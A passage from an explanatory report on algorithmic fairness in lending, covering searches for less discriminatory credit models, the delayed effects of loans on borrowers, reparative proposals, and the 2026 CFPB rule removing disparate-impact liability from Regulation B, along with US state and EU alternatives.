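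In practice, retraining can help, but not reliably. Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models of each type on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They repeatedly drew batches of up to 100 models and chose the one in each batch with the smallest gap on a separate sample. On fresh data, the chosen models' gaps were 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than average, depending on the type of model. Usefulness rose for random forests and fell for logistic regression. The same search on the German Credit loans produced no significant improvement.

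The chosen census model often did not turn out to have the smallest gap. For random forests, it had the smallest gap in its batch only 30% to 37% of the time. A lender searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing the lender for that.

A lender also needs to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat each retrained model as a random draw. If the smallest gap after t models is u, they show that one more model would reduce it on average by no more than u · p_t, where

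p_t = 1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. For a gap of 10 points and a δ of 5%, the limit is 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.10 after 1,000. The lender can stop when the limit falls below the improvement that would justify the cost of another model, and can show the calculation to a court.

In their experiments, the benefits diminished sooner, and after about 60 models each new one typically reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The gap often varied by about 20 points among models from the same training procedure, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. Training cost about $0.00004 per model.

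These results are probably too optimistic for lenders. Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000 records, while a lender may have millions. They expect models trained on more data to differ less. Their datasets also lacked repayment records. The models predicted whether people earned over $50,000, had a job or received a mortgage. An accurate model of the mortgage data therefore imitates past lenders' decisions, including any discrimination.

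A search can cover more than one type of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing types first, as a cheap starting point for lenders with few resources. They also report that in their earlier work, building fairness into the training of mortgage models reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without reducing accuracy.

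Proving that an alternative exists is harder for a rejected applicant than for the lender. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that straightforward searches for one need the original model, much of its training data or both.

### How lenders search in practice

Most lenders seem to search less widely than researchers did in these experiments. For *The Fair Lending Model*, published in June 2026, Black, Bogen, Koepke and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a team dedicated to monitoring compliance.

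These teams usually first check whether each input is related to protected characteristics and to creditworthiness. They then test the riskiest models for disparate impact, using adverse impact ratios, standardised mean differences and marginal effects (how much a change in one variable changes the outcome). One lender instead compared each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and treated a model as low-risk if it did not widen the historical difference between groups. A score could pass that check while ignoring useful information about individuals, as in the earlier example of a lender that gave everyone their group's average.

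When a team finds a disparity, it most often responds by dropping one input at a time. A few participants described firms that build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1–2% of the original. Other firms accept almost no loss in performance. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. But another participant said that some firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or even 5% through ordinary ageing before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce disparities.

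Business managers generally make the final choice, and can reject an alternative if they accept the legal risk. Many firms also keep race data from the people who build models, for fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. At some firms, the builders can't see the fairness test results either. One engineer said they would be told to change the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

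Some firms are relaxing this separation. One gives its builders a tool that estimates disparities without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it so that they can't infer race from the results. Another allows group data in its model search, but only to compare finished models. This matters because builders who learn early that one input causes most of a disparity can look for a substitute, while a compliance team that sees only the finished model may have little choice but to drop the input.

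Participants mostly attributed their work to regular examinations by regulators rather than to lawsuits. The interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is. They left out small lenders and state regulators, and participants may have been reluctant to admit shortcomings. The data also predate the CFPB's 2026 change to its disparate impact rules, so firms may now search less.

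### Taking decisions away from staff

When discrimination arises from employees' discretion, a lender can have software make the decision instead. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, using the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them, so lenders had little reason to worry about default.

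Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with more racial animus. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. Howell and colleagues conclude that automation helped partly by removing human bias, and partly by making small loans worthwhile and letting banks serve a wider area. They found that differences in application behaviour, existing banking relationships, business performance and fraud did not fully explain the results.

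The strongest objection to applying this finding more widely is that, because of the guarantee, the software mostly had to process applications rather than predict who would repay, which is the hardest part of lending. In ordinary lending, a model that predicts default can reproduce any gap in the credit files, even if no employee is involved. In their mortgage data, Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained gaps in approvals were no smaller at fintech lenders.

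A lender must also choose the right outcome for the software to predict. A model trained on early defaults would probably repeat the mistake of the British examiners Dobbie and colleagues studied, and more consistently.

### When better predictions widen the gap

A more accurate model can increase inequality without using race. Suppose the two-band lender could not yet tell its bands apart. It would estimate the same 76.5% chance of repayment for all 2,000 applicants and offer them all its break-even interest rate of 30.7%. Once it could tell the bands apart, it would offer 11.1% to the high band, which contains 700 members of A and 400 of B. Everyone else would face a rate of 66.7% or a refusal, so the more accurate model would create a gap between A and B that did not exist before.

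In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to compare traditional predictions of default with those from machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their simulated credit market, it increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups. They attribute this mainly to machine learning's flexibility in capturing relationships between borrowers' characteristics and default, and less to its ability to infer race from other inputs.

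The main weakness of this evidence is that the market was simulated. Real lenders might use the technology to reach people they had previously refused, and data on existing mortgages say little about how those people would repay. Albanesi and Vamossy's more encouraging results for minority borrowers also suggest that the effect depends on which model the new one replaces and which borrowers' risk it predicts more accurately.

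A lender can combine a more accurate model with a fairness adjustment. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

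Adversarial debiasing penalises a model during training if a second model can predict applicants' group from the first model's output. The debiased model was less accurate than the neural network, but better than the simple regression on both measures. A lender that moves from a simple model to a complex one could therefore give up some of the gain in accuracy to narrow the gap. Reweighing the training records instead raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced AUC by 1.1 points. Both ratios are above four-fifths, but neither shows whether the additional borrowers would be better off with their loans.

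### What a loan does to its borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, offered an early model of that question. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If ρ is the chance of repaying, the expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

This is zero when ρ is two-thirds. People below that level lose points on average by borrowing. A refusal leaves the score unchanged, so the average change for a whole group is

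Δμ = Σ (share of the group at score x) × (approval rate at x) × Δ(x)

With these numbers, a high-band borrower at the two-band lender gains 52.5 points on average, and a low-band borrower loses 15.

| Loans to the 1,000 members of group B | Average change in B's score |
|---|---|
| 400 high-band (the original rule) | +21.0 |
| 400 high-band and 300 low-band (equal approval rates) | +16.5 |
| 400 high-band and 600 low-band (everyone) | +12.0 |

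Under equal approval rates, group B's average score would rise by less than under the original rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Although the average would still rise, 120 of the 300 extra borrowers would default and lose 150 points each. In a group with only 100 high-band members, making 700 loans would lower the average score by 3.75 points. Liu and colleagues call such a decline active harm.

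The same policy could help a different set of applicants. If the 300 extra borrowers each had a 75% chance of repaying, they would gain 18.75 points on average, and B's average score would rise by 26.6 points instead of 21. An ordinary lender might well refuse them. If it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Applicants with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying are too risky for the lender but would gain on average from a loan, so a rule that increases lending can help them.

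Liu and colleagues show the general pattern with an outcome curve, which plots a group's average change in score against its approval rate. As the lender approves more people, starting with the safest, the curve rises to a peak and then falls, eventually below zero if enough of the group are risky. Whether a fairness rule helps the group therefore depends on the approval rate it produces.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" shows that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged a disadvantaged group's average credit score. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the group. This can happen when the group has a lower approval rate overall, but its members' credit scores vary so widely that the lender already approves a larger share of its good payers than of the other group's. Equalising those shares can then mean approving fewer of the disadvantaged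 group's members.

Liu and colleagues also simulated lending with the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. They included only Black and white people, and 18% of the population was Black.

| Lender's loss on a default, relative to its profit on a repaid loan | Effect of demographic parity on Black people's average score |
|---|---|
| 4 times | Decline |
| 10 times | No decline |

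When defaults cost the lender ten times its profit on a good loan, it lent so cautiously that equal approval rates did not expand lending enough to lower Black people's average score. Neither the profit-maximising policy nor equal opportunity lowered that average in either case.

The simulation shows that a policy meant to help a group can harm it, but not that demographic parity would do so in a real market. The researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points as a simple illustration. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, low-band borrowers would gain 15 points on average instead of losing 15, and equal approval rates would help group B. The model also leaves out what borrowers do with the money. A borrower who buys a car, gets a better job and later defaults may still be better off than she would have been without the loan. A default may also do her far more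 harm than lowering her score.

Liu and colleagues also considered a lender that underestimates one group's scores. Such a lender approves too few of the group's members, so a fairness rule has more room to help. Evidence that a lender underestimates a group's creditworthiness is therefore a stronger reason to increase the group's approvals than unequal approval rates alone.

### Designing for later outcomes

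If a lender can predict how loans affect borrowers, it can pursue good outcomes directly. Liu and colleagues suggest raising a disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that trains a model to be as accurate as possible while satisfying set conditions on later outcomes. The method relies on measurements of how the previous model's decisions affected people, which may offer little guidance about the kinds of applicant that model always refused.

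Lenders might also benefit over time from a fairer policy. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider people who borrow, see their scores change and later apply again to the same lender. Suppose an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, which is just enough for the lender to break even on average. If she repays, her score rises and her next loan should be profitable, and if she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time. Approving her now may therefore be worth more to the lender than the return on the first loan alone.

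Valdrighi and colleagues prove that giving enough weight to fairness can reduce the lender's later losses under two conditions. The fairness rule must aim to improve the position of the worse-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate, and lending to a break-even applicant from that group must leave her less costly to the lender than refusing her would. If the rule instead aims at equality and lowers approvals in the better-off group, the lender's gains on one group must also outweigh its losses on the other. In their experiments with credit-score data, policies that gave fairness only a little weight did worse than fairer ones once borrowers' scores had changed. The argument depends on borrowers coming back, because a bank gains nothing from improving a customer's credit record if she takes her next loan from a competitor.

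A fall in the lender's measured losses may also be a bad sign. Suppose a lender counts an error each time it refuses someone who would have repaid. If it refuses 100 people who each have a 60% chance of repaying, it makes about 60 errors. If earlier loans had gone badly and cut each person's chance to 20%, the same refusals would produce only about 20 errors. The lender would look more accurate because these people had become worse off. Anyone evaluating a remedy therefore needs to track borrowers' finances as well as the lender's results.

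### Lending programmes and reparations

A separate cut-off for each group would let a lender equalise approval or error rates exactly, with the drawbacks described earlier. A programme for underserved groups can be more selective. The two-band lender might limit one to the 150 members of group B who fell into the low band because another lender had overcharged them.

If the overcharging harmed only the borrowers' credit records, the programme can cover its own costs. If the overcharging also reduced their chance of repaying to 60%, and the lender lends each of them $1,000 at its usual 11.1%, it will collect about $100,000 on $150,000 of loans, and someone will have to cover the $50,000 shortfall. On Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the borrowers' credit scores would also fall by 15 points on average. In that case, clearing their old debts or correcting their records might help them more than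 a new loan.

*Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more ambitious remedy, a "reparative" algorithm that would help redress the harms of past housing discrimination instead of only treating today's applicants consistently. It argues that a mortgage algorithm that takes applicants' wealth as given can't be fair, because redlining, exclusionary zoning and other practices kept Black families from owning homes and building wealth. The paper uses historical census data and recent mortgage records to examine how housing discrimination shaped the wealth of different racial groups and to estimate what housing reparations would cost in the context of algorithmic lending.

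The strongest objection is that credit is a poor form of compensation. Borrowers have to repay it, and a family that defaults on a mortgage can lose its home and savings. Lowering a lender's cut-off for Black applicants would also leave out people whom discrimination had harmed so badly that they never applied. The objection is much weaker against grants. A grant for a deposit would reduce the amount a family needs to borrow, and a government that had taken part in the discrimination could pay for it.

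Grants might not remove the gap in credit. Bakker and colleagues estimated that income and wealth explain at most 35% of the gaps in repayment, so many applicants with more savings might still have low scores. But compensation can be justified without improving anyone's credit score. If the aim is to repair a loss of wealth, the relevant measure is the amount restored, and a lender's approval rate reflects that indirectly at best.

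## What each finding counts for in law

Whether a court would make a lender adopt any of these remedies depends on what testing found and which law covers the loan. Since July 2026, the federal regulation under the ECOA has recognised only disparate treatment. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact, but only in housing and home loans.

### From a finding to a claim

A gap in approval rates does not prove disparate impact or disparate treatment. It can begin a disparate-impact claim, but in a disparate-treatment case it is only circumstantial evidence, because the lender may have treated every application alike. Industry groups asked the CFPB to declare that statistical gaps alone can't establish disparate treatment, but the agency left the question to the courts.

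A direct effect comes closer to proving disparate treatment. If Lender 1's software uses group as an input, a tester can change that input and show that the decision changes, without needing evidence of prejudice. An estimate from loan records is weaker evidence, because unrecorded savings could produce the same number. A plaintiff would probably also need evidence about individuals, such as two similar files that staff handled differently.

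No US discrimination statute requires a lender's score to be calibrated. A calibration failure matters mainly because it can weaken the lender's justification for a gap. On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, women paid more than men with the same level of risk, and a woman could argue that no business need explained the difference. But adding sex to the model would be disparate treatment, so she would have to find a model that fixed the error without using sex.

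An inherited disadvantage is not disparate treatment by the present lender. Suppose again that an earlier lender overcharged 150 members of group B because of their group. They could sue that lender, but the ECOA gives them only five years to do so, and a missed payment can stay on a credit report for seven. They would need a disparate-impact claim against the present lender.

### The three-step test

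A plaintiff who claims disparate impact first has to show that a particular practice caused a disparity. The lender must then show a business justification. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

The two-band lender's cut-off would probably satisfy the first step, since it causes a large gap in approval rates. The lender could reply that it can't lend to the low band at a price many people would accept. The plaintiff would then need a model that identifies more of B's good payers at a similar cost, and enough of the lender's data to prove it.

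The Supreme Court tightened the first step in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit had accused a state agency of concentrating tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It also required plaintiffs to show "robust causality" by pointing to a policy that caused the disparity, so that defendants don't have to answer for disparities they did not create. The non-profit lost when the case returned to the trial court, because it had challenged the agency's general use of discretion rather than a specific practice.

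This is a different causal question from whether an applicant's race caused her refusal. It concerns the effect of a policy on a gap:

effect of the practice = gap with the practice − gap without it

In the earlier example, Lender 2 could cut its gap from 22 points to 12 by ignoring cash reserves and using income alone, so its use of reserves causes 10 points of the gap. This calculation doesn't require imagining an applicant with a different race, so it avoids most of the philosophical trouble with counterfactual fairness. But the answer depends on what replaces the practice. If the lender instead approved everyone with a high income and nobody else, the gap would be 20 points, and its use of reserves would account for only 2.

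The harder problem is what it means for a lender to have "created" a disparity. Lender 2 did not cause members of B to have smaller reserves. Appeals courts have disagreed about similar facts:

- In 2018 the Fourth Circuit considered a Virginia trailer park that required adult residents to prove they were in the country legally. It held that Latino tenants could meet the causation requirement because the policy was likely to expose them disproportionately to eviction, even though the park had not caused differences in immigration status.
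- In 2019 the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim against Dallas landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers. It reasoned partly that their policy had not caused most voucher holders to be Black.

Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, few disparate-impact claims against a credit score could succeed, because scores mostly reflect differences already in people's credit files. The Fourth Circuit's reading fits the doctrine's history better. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, the employer required a high-school diploma. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The company had not created that difference, but it still lost because the diploma had no proven connection to the jobs.

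### Why the CFPB removed the effects test

From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, replaced that reference with a statement that the ECOA does not provide for such a test. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they are proxies that a lender "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of their group.

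Approval data rarely show whether a lender intended to discriminate. In the earlier example of a lender that uses applicants' home language to predict repayment, an executive who chose language to keep group B out would break the law. But if a machine-learning model selected language from 200 possible inputs, perhaps nobody intended to exclude group B. Internal emails could therefore matter more than any fairness metric when a court assesses intent.

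The CFPB argues mainly from the ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and that phrase describes a result. The ECOA forbids a lender "to discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other characteristics, and has no similar phrase.

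The CFPB also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims discourages new products and leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Lenders that balance approvals by race to avoid lawsuits may be doing what the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids.

### The case against the rule

Critics can fairly reply that the Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans also forbids lenders "to discriminate" because of race, without mentioning results, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. The ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system.

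Evidence of what Congress intended mostly favours the critics. When Congress extended the ECOA to race in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs*. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a non-profit, and three other organisations filed to overturn the rule. Under the ECOA, courts must consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that violations can be unintentional. The CFPB replies that intent comes in degrees and that a committee report can't override a statute's text.

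Earlier court decisions give limited guidance on whether the ECOA covers disparate impact. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit ruled for a widow without requiring her to prove intent. American Express had cancelled her card under a general policy when her husband died. Two other appeals courts have only assumed that the ECOA covers disparate impact. The CFPB points out that none of these courts closely analysed the statute's text.

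The CFPB's practical argument is weaker than its textual one. Critics complained that the agency gave no example of a lender balancing approvals by race to avoid disparate-impact liability. The interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* suggest that many lenders worry more about liability for using race, since they keep race data away from the people who build their models.

### Programmes and discouragement

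The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which let a lender reserve credit for a disadvantaged group despite the general ban on discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. NCLC adds that programmes based on other protected characteristics need evidence that each borrower would have gone without credit because of that characteristic. The requirements for non-profit programmes and programmes authorised by law have not changed.

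The ECOA lets the CFPB set standards for these programmes, and the legislators who settled the Act's final wording in 1976 wanted exemptions only for people who effectively could not get credit otherwise. But Congress also allowed for-profit programmes that meet "special social needs", and NFHA argues that the new standards effectively eliminate them. The two-band lender might still be able to help the 150 overcharged applicants by opening its programme to everyone the earlier lender overcharged, whatever their group.

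Lenders face other pressures too. The CFPB has withdrawn its 2020 advice on designing such programmes, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, is investigating Wells Fargo's programme. In November 2026 California joined other states in a letter to the bank opposing the investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

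A third change narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to words and images that a lender knows, or should know, would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of their group. Advertising aimed at one group does not count as discouraging others.

This could reduce the legal value of paired tests. In the CFPB's own branch visits, staff showed less interest in Black testers' applications, which is not obviously a statement of the required kind. A customer who leaves without applying may also struggle to bring an ordinary disparate-treatment claim, because the ECOA protects "applicants".

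### The lawsuits

NFHA and the other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in federal district court in Boston on 29 October. They challenge the same three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither court had ruled by early December.

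The plaintiffs could win without the court deciding what the ECOA means. NFHA's complaint also challenges the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis, its 32-day public comment period and the authority of its acting director. If a judge struck down the rule on one of those grounds alone, the CFPB could try to issue it again. Even if the rule survives, a court need not adopt the CFPB's reading of the ECOA, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes.

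### Home loans and state law

For now, a plaintiff's options depend on the type of loan and the state.

| Law | Loans covered | Disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | Not under the CFPB's rule, which courts may reject |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans, including those secured on a home | Yes |
| Civil Rights Act of 1866 | All credit | No, only intentional discrimination |
| State discrimination laws | Varies | Yes in some states |

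In January 2026 HUD proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would remove a detailed guide to disparate-impact claims and probably make HUD less likely to bring them, but it can't undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. NCLC therefore advises consumers to keep using the Fair Housing Act for home loans and state law for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. It lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

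In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance defending disparate-impact liability in lending and other areas. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite federal or state statutes. It creates no new rights, but it warns lenders that these states still intend to enforce disparate-impact law.

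New Jersey, which did not sign the guidance, has its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The argument is persuasive against a lender that closes its gap by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but less so against one that drops an uninformative input, or compares finished models and applies the one it chooses to everybody. Even so, a lender that picks a model because it approves more members of group B might worry about the CFPB's ban on criteria designed to advantage a group. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, but it declined to add anything to the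 rule.

### The European approach

EU law forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a claimant has established a presumption of discrimination, the lender must prove necessity. The lender therefore bears much of the burden that an American plaintiff bears at the third step of a disparate impact case.

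Statistical credit scoring can also be direct discrimination. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender whose scores used sex and native language, among other factors. The lender had refused a Finnish-speaking man who would have got credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine training data for bias and document how the systems work, and lenders must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using them. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or a maximum acceptable gap. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

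### Which tests a US lender still has reason to run

Every US lender has reason to test for disparate treatment. If its software uses applicants' group as an input, the lender can rerun the software with the group changed. It can also check whether someone deliberately chose other inputs as stand-ins for group. If employees make decisions, it can compare how they handled similar files.

Under the ECOA, a lender that sends paired testers to its own branches and corrects any likely violations can generally keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs. This privilege does not cover analysis of existing loan files, so a regression or an adverse impact ratio could become evidence against the lender that calculated it.

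Mortgage lenders and lenders in states with a disparate-impact law still have reason to calculate those ratios and search for less discriminatory alternatives. A company that makes only personal loans in other states has much less reason to do so. The ECOA protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down, so such a company probably risks little under that law by stopping its tests now.

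Some lenders may already be doing so. Two of the plaintiffs in NFHA's suit, BLDS and SolasAI, help companies test for discrimination, and they report losing work as clients respond to the rule. Their reports are not neutral evidence, because they have to show harm to sue, but the lost work is what one would expect.

Lenders have commercial reasons to check calibration. A lender whose score uses age also has a legal reason, because the ECOA permits the use of age in a scoring system only if the system is demonstrably sound. No US statute requires lenders to test for counterfactual fairness or trace how their applicants' files came to differ.

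### Unfairness law as a substitute

Consumer protection law could cover some practices that the ECOA may no longer reach. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this standard to discrimination for the first time, in a case against Passport, a group of car dealerships it accused of charging Black and Latino customers more.

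*Algorithmic UDAP* argues that unfairness and disparate impact are different tests, although the FTC treated them much alike in the Passport case. Suppose a pricing model saves 1,000 borrowers $100 each but wrongly charges 50 members of group B an extra $500 each. The savings total $100,000 and the harm totals $25,000, so the model might well pass the unfairness test. Under disparate impact, the lender would lose if another model could produce the same savings without the overcharge.

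Unfairness law can also cover errors that affect every group equally. For example, if a lender knows that missing credit limits make careful borrowers look risky and does nothing about it, the people it refuses may have an unfairness claim, because they could hardly have avoided an error they didn't know about. A borrower who accepted an expensive loan without comparing offers would have a weaker claim.

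Federal agencies are unlikely to develop this theory soon. The CFPB announced in 2022 that it would treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but a court threw out the relevant part of its examiners' manual in 2023, and the CFPB dropped its appeal in 2025. States have more room to develop the theory because all fifty have similar laws, but seven exempt most lenders and nine limit private suits against lenders and insurers. Unfairness law would therefore add the most to existing protections in states where it covers lenders and the discrimination statute does not cover disparate impact.
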